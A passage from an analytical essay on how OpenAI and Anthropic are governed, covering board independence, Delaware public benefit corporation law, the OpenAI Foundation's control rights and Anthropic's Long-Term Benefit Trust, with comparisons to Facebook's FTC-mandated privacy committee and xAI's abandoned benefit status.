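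Vélez and Vince pose a different problem because their banks are both OpenAI customers. Dina read their appointments as preparation for a stock market listing, and Vince will chair the audit committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. Nasdaq's limit on business ties would probably not exclude either man. OpenAI has annualised revenue of about $50 billion, so one bank could pay it up to $2.5 billion a year without crossing the 5% threshold. An ordinary customer relationship is a weak tie, and a customer who dislikes the product can be a tough director. But the memorandum leaves it to the company's board to decide whether a director's outside interests could compromise his judgment, and OpenAI has not published the standard the board uses.

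OpenAI says it shares directors to keep the mission and commercial success moving together and "to avoid fragmented governance". This is a serious argument, because a separate nonprofit board would learn about the business secondhand, as the 2023 board often did, and could end up fighting a company board that knew much more. Both organisations also have the same mission, which already comes first in decisions about safety and security.

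Sharing directors is also common in corporate groups. It causes little trouble when a parent owns all of a subsidiary, because there are no other shareholders whose interests could differ. But the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI's shares, so other shareholders receive most of the gains. Delaware's leading case on shared directors in this situation is *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal owned 50.5% of UOP and bought the rest for $21 a share. Two people who sat on both boards had used UOP's information to prepare a study for Signal. The study concluded that paying up to $24 would be a good investment, but they did not show it to UOP's outside directors. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors owe each company undivided loyalty, however many boards they sit on. It added that the result might have been entirely different if UOP had let a committee of independent directors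 negotiate.

The Foundation could use the same remedy without splitting the boards. Kolter, Christiano and lawyers who work only for the Foundation could represent it whenever its interests differ from the company's, for instance in deciding how much staff the company must provide for oversight. That would preserve the information flow that OpenAI values. It would not make the Foundation independent of investors, because the Foundation is itself one of the largest investors. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, and even a Foundation board that shared no members with the company's board would have a reason to want its value to grow.

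### Anthropic's board

Anthropic has less overlap than OpenAI between its board and the people who elect it, but more insiders in certain posts. The trustees who elect four of Anthropic's seven directors do not sit on the board. Five of the directors are not employees, so the board could probably meet Nasdaq's requirement for a majority of independent directors even without the exemption for controlled companies. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, the five include Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and both members of the safety and risk committee, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell.

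The exception is the committee that handles nominations and corporate governance. Daniela Amodei could not normally sit on it because she is Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption for controlled companies to put her on it.

The rationale for Nasdaq's exemption is that a controller will pick the directors anyway, so an independent committee would achieve little. That partly applies to Anthropic, where the trust and the co-founders together choose every director, so Daniela Amodei's place on the nominating committee adds little to the founders' power over elections. Her place could matter more for the committee's other work, because nominating committees usually also recommend who serves on the board's other committees and organise the board's annual self-evaluation. If Anthropic's does the same, Amodei, as president, has a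 say in who joins the committee that reviews the safety of her company's models. OpenAI accepted a stricter rule in the memorandum, which allows only independent directors on its nominating committee.

Whether Anthropic's outside directors are independent of its founders depends on the trustees. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but the founders helped choose the first ones. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the selection of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

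A founder who picks a like-minded trustee gets someone who understands the company's purpose but may share his blind spots, even if the two have no financial ties. An outsider can't easily tell which matters more until the trustees disagree with the founders about something important, and no such dispute has become public.

### Do independent directors make a difference?

Researchers have studied independent directors for decades, mostly asking whether companies with more of them earn more. *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 2002) compared the boards of 934 large American companies in 1991 with their profits, share returns, market value relative to assets and other measures of performance from 1985 to 1995. Companies with more independent boards did no better than others. Companies that did badly tended to add independent directors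 afterwards, but there was no sign that this helped.

Such a comparison cannot show what effect independent directors have. If struggling companies recruit them, the directors will look ineffective even when they help. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2010), in their review *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, treat this as the field's central difficulty, because companies choose their boards for reasons related to company performance.

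Studies that get around the problem give a more favourable picture. Nguyen and Nielsen (2010), in *The Value of Independent Directors*, looked at sudden deaths of directors, because their timing is unrelated to the company's fortunes. Share prices fell by 0.85% on average when the director was independent. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, used the American rules of the early 2000s that forced many companies to add outside directors. Results improved at companies that outsiders could easily learn about and worsened where information was hard to get, as measured by signs such as the number of analysts following a company and the size of their forecast errors.

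The evidence on misconduct is somewhat more favorable to independent directors. *An Empirical Analysis of the Relation Between the Board of Director Composition and Financial Statement Fraud* (Beasley, 1996) compared 75 companies that had committed accounting fraud with 75 similar ones that had not. Outsiders held about 50% of board seats at the fraudulent companies and about 65% at the others. This does not prove that outsiders prevented fraud, because honest managers may be more willing to accept them. *Outside Directors and CEO Turnover* (Weisbach, 1988) found in a sample of 367 companies that boards dominated by outsiders were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor results.

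None of these studies measured safety. Accounting fraud comes closest, since a manager who hides losses from directors behaves much like one who hides a failed safety test. But auditors check every listed company's accounts against common standards, and directors reviewing a model's safety have nothing comparable to rely on. Duchin and colleagues' finding also suggests caution, because few businesses are harder for an outsider to understand than a frontier AI developer. Independent directors can achieve little without information, as Boeing's example shows. When the first 737 MAX crashed in 2018, all but one of Boeing's directors came from outside the company, but the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety.

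A study of banks may carry over best, because it separates shareholders' losses from other people's gains. *Corporate Governance in the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) examined 296 financial companies in 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards had worse share returns during the crisis. One reason was that they raised more new capital, which made the banks safer for their creditors but left existing shareholders worse off. Someone who cared about the people a collapsing bank would have hurt might still think the independent directors did well, and for an AGI developer, the people its failure could hurt matter most.

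### Directors who understand frontier AI

Almost everyone who understands frontier AI well enough to challenge a developer's staff has worked for a developer, has taken money from one or has close friends at one. Christiano, for example, led alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He later founded a research nonprofit and was one of Anthropic's first five trustees until he joined the US government in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation called him an "independent voice", which is a fair description of his views on the industry's safeguards. On the day he joined the board, he wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's practices.

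The Foundation did not mention in its announcement whether Christiano still has shares from his years at OpenAI. It did say that, as a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and everything to do with OpenAI. OpenAI's safety committee gained his expertise, but he can no longer advise the government on the testing he had worked on.

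Kolter also has ties to the industry through Gray Swan AI, a start-up he co-founded that tests the security of AI systems and works with AI developers. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave people like the executives OpenAI added after the 2023 crisis, whose experience was in large organisations and regulation. They are independent of the AI field but may have to trust management's interpretation of test results.

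Expertise alone does not make directors cautious. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that American banks whose independent directors knew more about finance took more risk before the 2008 crisis and did worse during it. The directors may have understood the risks and judged them worthwhile for shareholders. In AI, the comparable danger is a technically gifted director who shares the staff's excitement about what the next model could do. Christiano's public warnings are some protection against that, and a list of qualifications would not easily provide the same protection.

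Congress took a middle course for audit committees in 2002. Every member must be independent, the company must disclose whether at least one is a financial expert, and the committee can hire its own advisers at the company's expense. This lets members who are not accountants test what managers tell them. A safety committee could work the same way, with one or two directors from the field and a budget for outside specialists whom management does not choose. Anthropic's committee would gain the most from such a budget, since neither of its members is an AI researcher. However, Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines and knows how a company behaves when a regulator can refuse its product.

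Drug trials offer another way to combine expertise and independence. A committee of specialists reviews the results of a large trial while it is still running and can recommend stopping it. Its members usually know the disease well and often know the company's scientists, but they are not allowed to have a financial stake in the drug. The equivalent for AI would be to accept directors who have worked in the field, but not those who currently hold shares in any developer or receive fees or job offers from one.

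### Facebook's privacy committee

The most detailed American attempt to make a board committee independent of a founder came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and polices competition. In July 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy settlement. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, could have replaced the members of an ordinary committee at will. The accompanying order, which a judge approved in April 2020, was meant to make the people checking the company's privacy practices more independent of him.

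It did so at several points:

- Nomination: a separate committee of independent directors chooses the members of the privacy committee.
- Qualifications: members must be able to understand privacy policies and compliance programmes, but they need not be specialists.
- Removal: only a supermajority of Facebook's board can dismiss a member.
- Staff: the privacy committee approves the compliance officers who run the privacy programme, and only the committee can remove them. Zuckerberg cannot.
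- Information: an outside assessor reports to the committee every quarter. The assessor must do its own testing and may not rely mainly on what managers say, and the FTC can approve or remove it.
- Personal liability: Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify to the FTC every quarter that the programme complies with the order. A false certificate can bring civil or criminal penalties.

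The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. Rohit Chopra, one of the dissenting commissioners, objected that it left Facebook's structure and financial incentives essentially unchanged. The committee could check whether the company followed its privacy procedures, but the settlement did not require the company to collect less data. Zuckerberg also kept his votes in board elections, so directors still needed his support to stay on the board.

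In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply fully with the order and proposed to tighten it, partly by banning the company from profiting from the data of users under 18. The agency relied partly on the outside assessor, who had found weaknesses in the privacy programme that the FTC considered a substantial risk to the public. It also cited some conduct from before the committee existed, such as a flaw in a messaging app for children. Meta called the move a political stunt and pointed to the billions it had spent on privacy.

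The assessor did its job by informing the regulator of weaknesses that Meta's managers had reason to play down. The committee is harder to judge because it publishes little about its work, and no public record shows it overruling Zuckerberg. In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to let AI systems handle up to 90% of its reviews of the privacy and social risks of new features. Outsiders do not know whether the committee questioned the plan.

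The rules on staff and information are the most worth copying for an AI developer. A chief executive can normally dismiss the head of safety. If only a committee could do so, the head of safety would have less reason to soften a report. The FTC could impose such terms because Facebook had broken an earlier order. California's attorney general also had leverage over OpenAI in 2025, when the company wanted his assurance that he would not object to its restructuring. He secured authority for the safety committee and one more Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board, but he let the Foundation's directors keep choosing their own successors.

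## Public benefit corporations: what the legal form requires

A company's legal form determines whose interests even an independent director must serve. Directors of Alphabet and Meta serve the company for the benefit of its shareholders, while directors of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are public benefit corporations (PBCs), must by law weigh shareholders' returns against other people's interests. Altman said in 2025 that the form would give OpenAI "a more understandable structure" (Fortune, 2025).

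A PBC pays tax like any other company, can distribute all its profits to shareholders and need not give anything away, though people often mistake it for a kind of charity. The law on PBCs does not require the giving that Anthropic and its founders have promised. The company has promised at least 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and its founders say they will give away 80% of their wealth, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report.

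### What the Delaware statute says

OpenAI and Anthropic are both registered in Delaware. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter, meaning a good effect, or the reduction of a bad one, on people or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. The benefit can be cultural, scientific, religious or almost anything else, and it need not relate to the company's business, so an oil company could name the promotion of literacy.

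The board must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the charter. The statute does not rank these three or specify how much weight each should get. A director meets her duty if her decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard is close to the business judgment rule.

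Directors get two further protections. They owe no duty to the outsiders whose interests they must weigh. Unless the charter says otherwise, a failure to balance also does not count as disloyalty or bad faith if the director has no conflict of interest. Since charters can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, a director who balances badly will usually pay no damages.

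At least every two years, the company must give its shareholders a statement of its public benefit objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about its results and an assessment of how well it did. The board chooses the objectives and standards. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter requires this. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2020), a law firm's briefing, describes these provisions as the less onerous kind.

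Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue to enforce the balancing duty. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. Shareholders who sue on behalf of an ordinary corporation face no minimum, according to a legal casebook from H2O. Two million dollars bought about 18,000 Anthropic shares at the opening price of $111.50, which a small fund or a few early employees could afford. OpenAI is unlisted, and 2% of it was worth about $15 billion, judging by the value of the Foundation's stake in September 2026. A stock market listing would therefore make it much easier to sue OpenAI's directors over the company's public purpose.

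Shareholders can also vote to give up the status. Until July 2020, a company needed two-thirds of the votes to become a PBC or to stop being one. According to Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020), the legislature removed this requirement, along with objecting shareholders' right to have a court set a fair price for their shares. Legislators wanted to make the form easier to adopt, but the change also made it easier to leave. The board now proposes a charter amendment to adopt or drop the status, and a simple majority of the outstanding votes can approve it.

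At Anthropic, the co-founders cast 50.1% of the general votes, so they could approve such a change alone unless the company's charter sets a higher threshold. But the board, where the trust elects most of the directors, would first have to propose it.

### The companies' stated purposes

Anthropic's stated purpose has changed little since 2021. Zach Stein-Perlman obtained the company's charters from the State of Delaware and wrote about them in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. According to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), the earliest charter gave the purpose as developing AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced this phrase with humanity's long-term benefit, the wording that Anthropic showed investors in 2026. The change gives directors who worry about catastrophe a stronger case for delay, because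 a delay that protects people ten years from now fits the new wording better.

Both versions also make the development of advanced AI part of the benefit. A board could easily defend a six-month pause in training under that purpose, but it would find it harder to defend giving up building models altogether. OpenAI's mission is more flexible in this respect, because the company could in principle help AGI benefit humanity without building it.

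OpenAI's wording has been more controversial. In its tax returns for 2022 and 2023, the nonprofit described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to The Week's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026). In its 2024 return, filed in late 2025, it gave the mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI (2026) used the same wording in its June public policy agenda. A scholar of nonprofit accountability, in The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, called the deletion of "safely" a significant shift that had gone largely unreported.

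The deletion changed less than it seems to, because the new wording was already in OpenAI's 2018 charter and a tax return does not set directors' duties. The California memorandum, which puts the mission first in safety decisions, does more than the deleted word did. The removal of the phrase about financial return may be more revealing, because a nonprofit that once claimed to be free of any need to make money now owns 26% of a company under great pressure to make it.

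When Google went public in 2004, its prospectus featured the motto "Don't be evil", which had no legal force. Anthropic's purpose is part of its charter, so its directors cannot drop it just by no longer mentioning it. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in Anthropic's preliminary prospectus, which also warns that the company cannot assure investors it will achieve that purpose. The warning shows little about Anthropic's sincerity, since companies selling shares routinely warn that they may not achieve their goals. But the column is right that a charter is not permanent, and xAI has already given up its public purpose.

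### How xAI gave up the status

Musk registered xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the form. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment overall. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that Nevada law required the company to have an outside party assess its impact every year and to publish a report. Both are optional under Delaware law.

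xAI dropped its public benefit corporation status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission. xAI did not announce the change. The public learned of it more than a year later, when CNBC found it in records filed with Nevada's secretary of state, as reported in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

Giving up its benefit corporation status had only slight legal consequences for xAI. The company no longer had to assess or report its effect on society, and its directors returned to the duties of directors at any other Nevada company. The change did not require a regulator's approval, and employees who had joined because of the public purpose had no legal claim.

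xAI could argue that it gave up only paperwork, because outsiders had no right to enforce the old purpose anyway. If that is true, the status had protected very few people in the first place.

### What the form permits and what it requires

The public benefit corporation is commonly said to allow, but not require, directors to put the public first. Such permission adds little, because directors of ordinary corporations mostly have it already. They can delay a model on the grounds that a disaster would hurt shareholders through lawsuits, regulation and a ruined reputation. Under the business judgment rule, a court will normally accept that explanation.

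Directors of an ordinary for-profit corporation can get into legal trouble if they say that shareholders will lose and that other people's gains justify it. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the founders of Craigslist, a classified-ads site, defended measures against eBay, a minority shareholder, as protecting the site's culture of public service. The Delaware court struck down two of the three measures and held that directors of a for-profit company cannot openly refuse to seek value for its shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can write in the minutes that they are accepting a loss to protect the public. This makes it easier for a board to record its real reasons and for an auditor or a successor to check them later.

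Delaware boards have some power to refuse a takeover offer. In 2011, a court let the directors of Airgas, which sells industrial gases, keep blocking a bid that they believed was too low. But if the price is clearly generous, distrust of the buyer is a weak defence at an ordinary corporation and a much better one at a PBC. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, slightly overstated the limit on ordinary boards when he told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors could not have refused Musk's offer just because they distrusted him with the "public square". His reason was that Musk was paying far more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth.

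Delaware's statute requires a public benefit corporation's board to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. A board that never considered the public would therefore be breaking the law. But competent lawyers can easily produce a record showing that the board considered the public, and the statute does not specify what the board must decide.

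The shareholders who can sue also have little reason to, because they usually gain when a company favours returns over the public, at least until something goes wrong. Someone who cared more about safety could buy enough Anthropic shares to qualify, but would have to show that the directors were uninformed, had a conflict of interest or made a decision no sensible person would approve. If she won, the court would be more likely to order the board to reconsider than to award damages.

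### Two boards and one dangerous model

Suppose two boards face the same choice. Tests suggest that a new model could help attackers shut down a power grid, and fixing the problem would take six months and cost $3 billion in lost profit. One board waits for the fix, and the other releases the model at once.

| Who might sue | Ordinary corporation | Public benefit corporation | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
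| A shareholder, over the delay | Would probably lose, unless the directors had admitted sacrificing returns for outsiders | Would almost certainly lose | There are no shareholders |
| A shareholder, over the early release | Could win if the directors had ignored safety | The same, but with enough shares could also claim a failure to balance | There are no shareholders |
| A harmed outsider, over the early release | Could sue the company for the harm, but not the directors for neglecting their duties | The same | The same |
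| The state, over the early release | Could enforce safety and consumer laws | The same | Could also sue the directors for abandoning the mission |

The board that waits is fairly safe under all three forms. At an ordinary corporation, it would need to describe the $3 billion as the price of avoiding something worse for the company, while at a PBC it could say that it did not want to endanger the grid. A nonprofit has no shareholders to complain. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* points out that OpenAI's nonprofit directors could dismiss Altman in 2023 because they had no duty to increase profits. In February 2025, the same nonprofit turned down a $97.4 billion offer from a group led by Musk without having to show that the price was too low.

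The board that releases early faces a greater risk of liability, though not mainly because of the PBC form. Directors of any Delaware corporation can be liable for bad faith if they make no effort to monitor a central safety risk or ignore clear warnings. After the 737 MAX crashes, a judge allowed Boeing's shareholders to bring such a claim, and in 2021 the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. But if the board in the example read the test results, debated them and released the model anyway, shareholders would probably lose, because this claim concerns directors who fail to look.

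At a PBC, a shareholder could also argue that the board gave too little weight to the people who depend on the grid. The directors would answer that they had considered those people and thought the model's benefits outweighed the risk to them. No court has said how large a risk would make that answer unreasonable.

Still, the claim would at least be possible against a PBC's directors. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that directors should consider the harm their company does to the wider economy, because most investors own shares in many companies. The Delaware court dismissed the case, ruling that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company. A PBC's directors cannot rely on that ruling, because the PBC statute requires them to consider the people the company affects.

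Only the nonprofit form lets the state sue over the mission itself, usually through an attorney general. Even so, directors who sincerely believed that an early release served the mission would have a good defence. They could also argue that the money from the release would pay for more charitable work.

OpenAI's directors work under a stricter rule than any of the three forms imposes. The California memorandum requires them to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, in safety and security decisions. If OpenAI's board released the model early because of the $3 billion, it would breach the memorandum, even if a court would accept the same decision from another PBC. *OpenAI Report Card* argues that it was never realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profits, but acknowledges that the memorandum requires it.

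### What research has found

Researchers have found that PBCs can raise money, but they have little evidence that the form changes how companies behave. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021) examined early-stage investment in PBCs from 2013 to 2019 and found that ordinary profit-seeking venture capital firms were funding them at significant rates. This weakens the fear that investors will avoid PBCs, but it may also mean that investors don't expect the public purpose to cost them anything.

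In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation*, Fisch and Solomon (2021) read the purposes in the charters of the most economically significant PBCs and found most of them too vague and aspirational to matter legally, or even to serve as a reliable check on the company. They also noted that shareholders keep control, much as in an ordinary corporation. Anthropic is an exception on control because of its trust, but a purpose as broad as the long-term benefit of humanity is vague in the way they describe.

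Reporting has been poor even where the law requires more than Delaware's does. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (Murray, 2015) found that fewer than one in ten of the benefit corporations it checked in states that require a public report had complied. Most were small, young businesses, and some may not have known about the rule. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have large legal departments, would not have that excuse.

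Researchers have learned almost nothing about PBCs from lawsuits, because there have been so few. No court had ruled against a Delaware PBC by 2025, which could mean that these companies behave well, that shareholders don't care, or that plaintiffs' lawyers see no money in a claim without damages. The third explanation is the most likely, because the statute gives directors so many protections.

Listed PBCs provide little guidance for AI companies. The Associated Press names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems, which converted in 2021, and notes that all are far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) suggested that some investors might discount Anthropic's shares because it is a PBC. The shares first traded about a third above the offering price, so any discount was hard to see, though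 nobody can know what Anthropic would have been worth without its public purpose.

### Whether the form is worth having

The best argument for the form is that it gives a careful board legal protection. Directors who want to delay a model don't have to invent a commercial reason, and a chief executive can tell an impatient investor that the law does not allow the board to consider returns alone. An engineer who objects to a release can quote the company's charter to her managers, although she has no right to enforce it. The form can also outlast other protections. Anthropic's filing covers the possibility that someone not bound by its mission will hold the trust's special share. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* says that directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions in that case.

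These advantages matter only if directors already want to use them. The same discretion also protects a reckless board, because almost any AI release can be described as good for humanity. A company could argue that each month of delay postpones a cure for some disease, and that would be hard to disprove. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" may not ask how to measure public benefit. She expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

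Shareholders also object that the form gives the board more power over them, and that directors who can appeal to a vague public interest are harder to hold responsible for bad management. Outsiders don't get the power that shareholders lose, so the board may end up less accountable to everyone.

A company can fix part of this without new legislation. Its charter can require an annual public statement and a check by an outside body. It can also treat a failure to balance competing interests as disloyalty, which would expose directors to damages. Some good candidates would refuse to serve on those terms, and insurance would cost more. An annual public statement would have far smaller drawbacks. For an AGI developer, it could list each model that the board delayed or released over an objection from its safety staff, with the reason and the estimated cost, so readers could see whether the public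 interest had ever changed a decision.

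## Control by a foundation or a trust

The directors of a public benefit corporation are allowed to put the public first, but shareholders who dislike the result can usually replace them. If a board delayed a dangerous model and the share price fell by a third, investors could elect new directors at the next annual meeting, and the new directors could legally release the model. OpenAI and Anthropic try to prevent this by letting people with no personal claim on the profits choose directors. The OpenAI Foundation can choose all of OpenAI's directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of Anthropic's.

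Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the 2023 post that introduced the trust, argues that as long as only shareholders can hold directors to account, the directors' incentives are much the same as at any other company. Changing those incentives requires someone other than shareholders to elect directors.

Control by a foundation or a trust takes away investors' votes but not their other means of pressure. They can refuse to put in more money, and staff who own shares can threaten to leave, as most of OpenAI's did in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI differ in how large a financial stake the controlling body holds. Anthropic's trust owns nothing of value, while the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI. The Foundation's directors cannot keep its gains, because a charity has no owners, but they are responsible for a large fortune.

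### OpenAI's path from nonprofit to Foundation

OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion when they set up the nonprofit in 2015, but it received only about $130 million. Training large models cost far more than donors would give, so in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors and staff. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors' returns were capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

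In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would have kept a large shareholding and funded causes such as health care and education, but would no longer have overseen the company. OpenAI said it needed far more capital than it had expected and that investors putting in that much wanted ordinary shares. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, later made part of its investment conditional on a restructuring by the end of 2025.

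The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, could block the plan because both supervise charities. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the plan. In May 2025, after both attorneys general had pressed the company, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

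The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The Foundation received 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation also received a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

Whether this was a good deal for the charity depends on how much profit one expects OpenAI to make. The nonprofit gave up its claim to profits above the caps, which OpenAI might never have earned, for shares worth about $130 billion at the time. But OpenAI had designed the cap for a future in which AGI produced wealth on an unprecedented scale. In that future the charity would have received nearly all the profits above the caps, and it can now expect about a quarter of them, plus whatever the warrant adds. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object partly because OpenAI had represented the exchange as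 fair or reasonable to the nonprofit from a financial point of view.

### What the Foundation can do

The Foundation controls the company through special shares, called Class N, which carry the sole right to appoint directors. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

- change its public benefit purpose or its corporate governance guidelines;
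- agree to a takeover or sell its main assets;
- create new shares that vote on directors, with an exception for some acquisitions;
- rewrite its charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Foundation's rights for harm.

The company must give the Foundation free access to its staff, research and models, as far as the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could therefore insist, within reason, that OpenAI provide twenty engineers to examine a model, for example.

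Bonta also secured ways to monitor the Foundation and the company. Members of one Foundation committee must be available to meet with his office twice a year, and the company's senior managers must be available every quarter. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. The Foundation must give his office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, a material reduction in its own rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. It must also pay for the experts he hires to review such a plan. Delaware obtained a broader but vaguer promise of advance notice of significant changes in governance.

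The weakest point is that the Foundation has its powers only while it holds the Class N shares, and under the memorandum its own board can decide to give up those shares. Nine of the board's eleven members are also directors of the company. Bonta's office would probably learn of the plan three weeks ahead, but the memorandum gives him no veto, so he would have to persuade a court to stop it. The agreements also describe the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole" but don't use that word for its power to remove them. Shareholders might therefore have some power to remove directors too, although only the Foundation could choose the replacements.

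A stock market listing could test the arrangement. Fortune (2026) quoted one observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI, finding it hard to list at a reasonable valuation because of its structure, asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. The attorneys general could refuse, because the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. But a later governor or attorney general may care more about OpenAI's jobs in California than about its charter.

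### A charity with a separate board

Not For Private Gain and like-minded groups proposed a different design, in which no director of the company would also sit on the board of the charity that controls it. The charity would appoint the company's directors, as the Foundation does now, but it would judge their work independently, with its own staff and lawyers. Directors who had approved a risky release could then expect questions from people who had taken no part in that decision.

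EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of dozens of California nonprofits, went further and urged the state to move the charity's assets to an independent organisation. California had done something similar in the 1990s, when the nonprofit insurer Blue Cross of California became a for-profit company and regulators pressed it until two new health foundations received more than $3 billion. The foundations have since paid for a great deal of health care and research, but they sold their shares in the insurer and so had no lasting say in how it treated its customers.

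A charity that controls a company therefore has trouble staying independent of it. A charity that only gives away money can easily be independent, but it cannot stop a dangerous model. To control a company, a charity has to know the business well enough to judge it, and the quickest way to learn is to have its directors sit on the company's board. This is much of OpenAI's case for shared directors, who it says prevent "fragmented governance".

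When opponents petitioned against its plans, OpenAI wrote to Bonta that many of their legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts", without addressing all of them. Its strongest argument for ordinary shares is that it needs capital, but that need is irrelevant to who directs the charity, because investors would hold the same shares whether or not the two boards overlapped. Investors might still prefer the overlap, since OpenAI's nonprofit directors consulted no investors the last time they acted against the chief executive.

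The memorandum also weakens the argument from information. The Foundation is entitled to access the company's staff and research, and Kolter may attend every company board meeting. A separate board with those rights would know far more than the directors did in 2023. *OpenAI Report Card* concluded after a year that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, "but not the intent". That seems a fair assessment of the boards. OpenAI kept to what the memorandum requires, and the attorneys general could have asked for a majority of separate directors in 2025, when they had the most leverage.

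### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders built an ordinary company with investors and then gave one share to a trust. This Class T share lets the trustees elect and remove four of the seven directors, but generally carries no other vote. Anthropic says in its Form S-1 that the trustees should have no financial interest in the company and should know about fields such as AI safety and national security.

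The trust's own lawyers describe its legal design in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust is a purpose trust, meaning it exists to serve an aim rather than enrich named people. Its right to elect directors grew in stages as time passed and the company raised money. The lawyers called the arrangement a modest experiment.

Trustees serve one-year terms. The first five, in 2023, were Jason Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl, of the charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson, of Effective Ventures; the safety researcher Paul Christiano; and Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Only Shah, now the chair, remains. By October 2026, one seat was empty and the other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads the defence think tank Center for a New American Security; Ben Bernanke,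 the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, the newest trustee (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement of the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. Anthropic has not explained how much influence this gives it, which could range from being told of the choice as a courtesy to having a veto.

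The trust has used its power over the board slowly. TIME reported in 2024 that the trust would be able to choose a majority of the directors by that November, but the trust did not fill a majority of the seats until 2026. It first chose Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, in 2024, followed by Reed Hastings in 2025 and Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan in 2026. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

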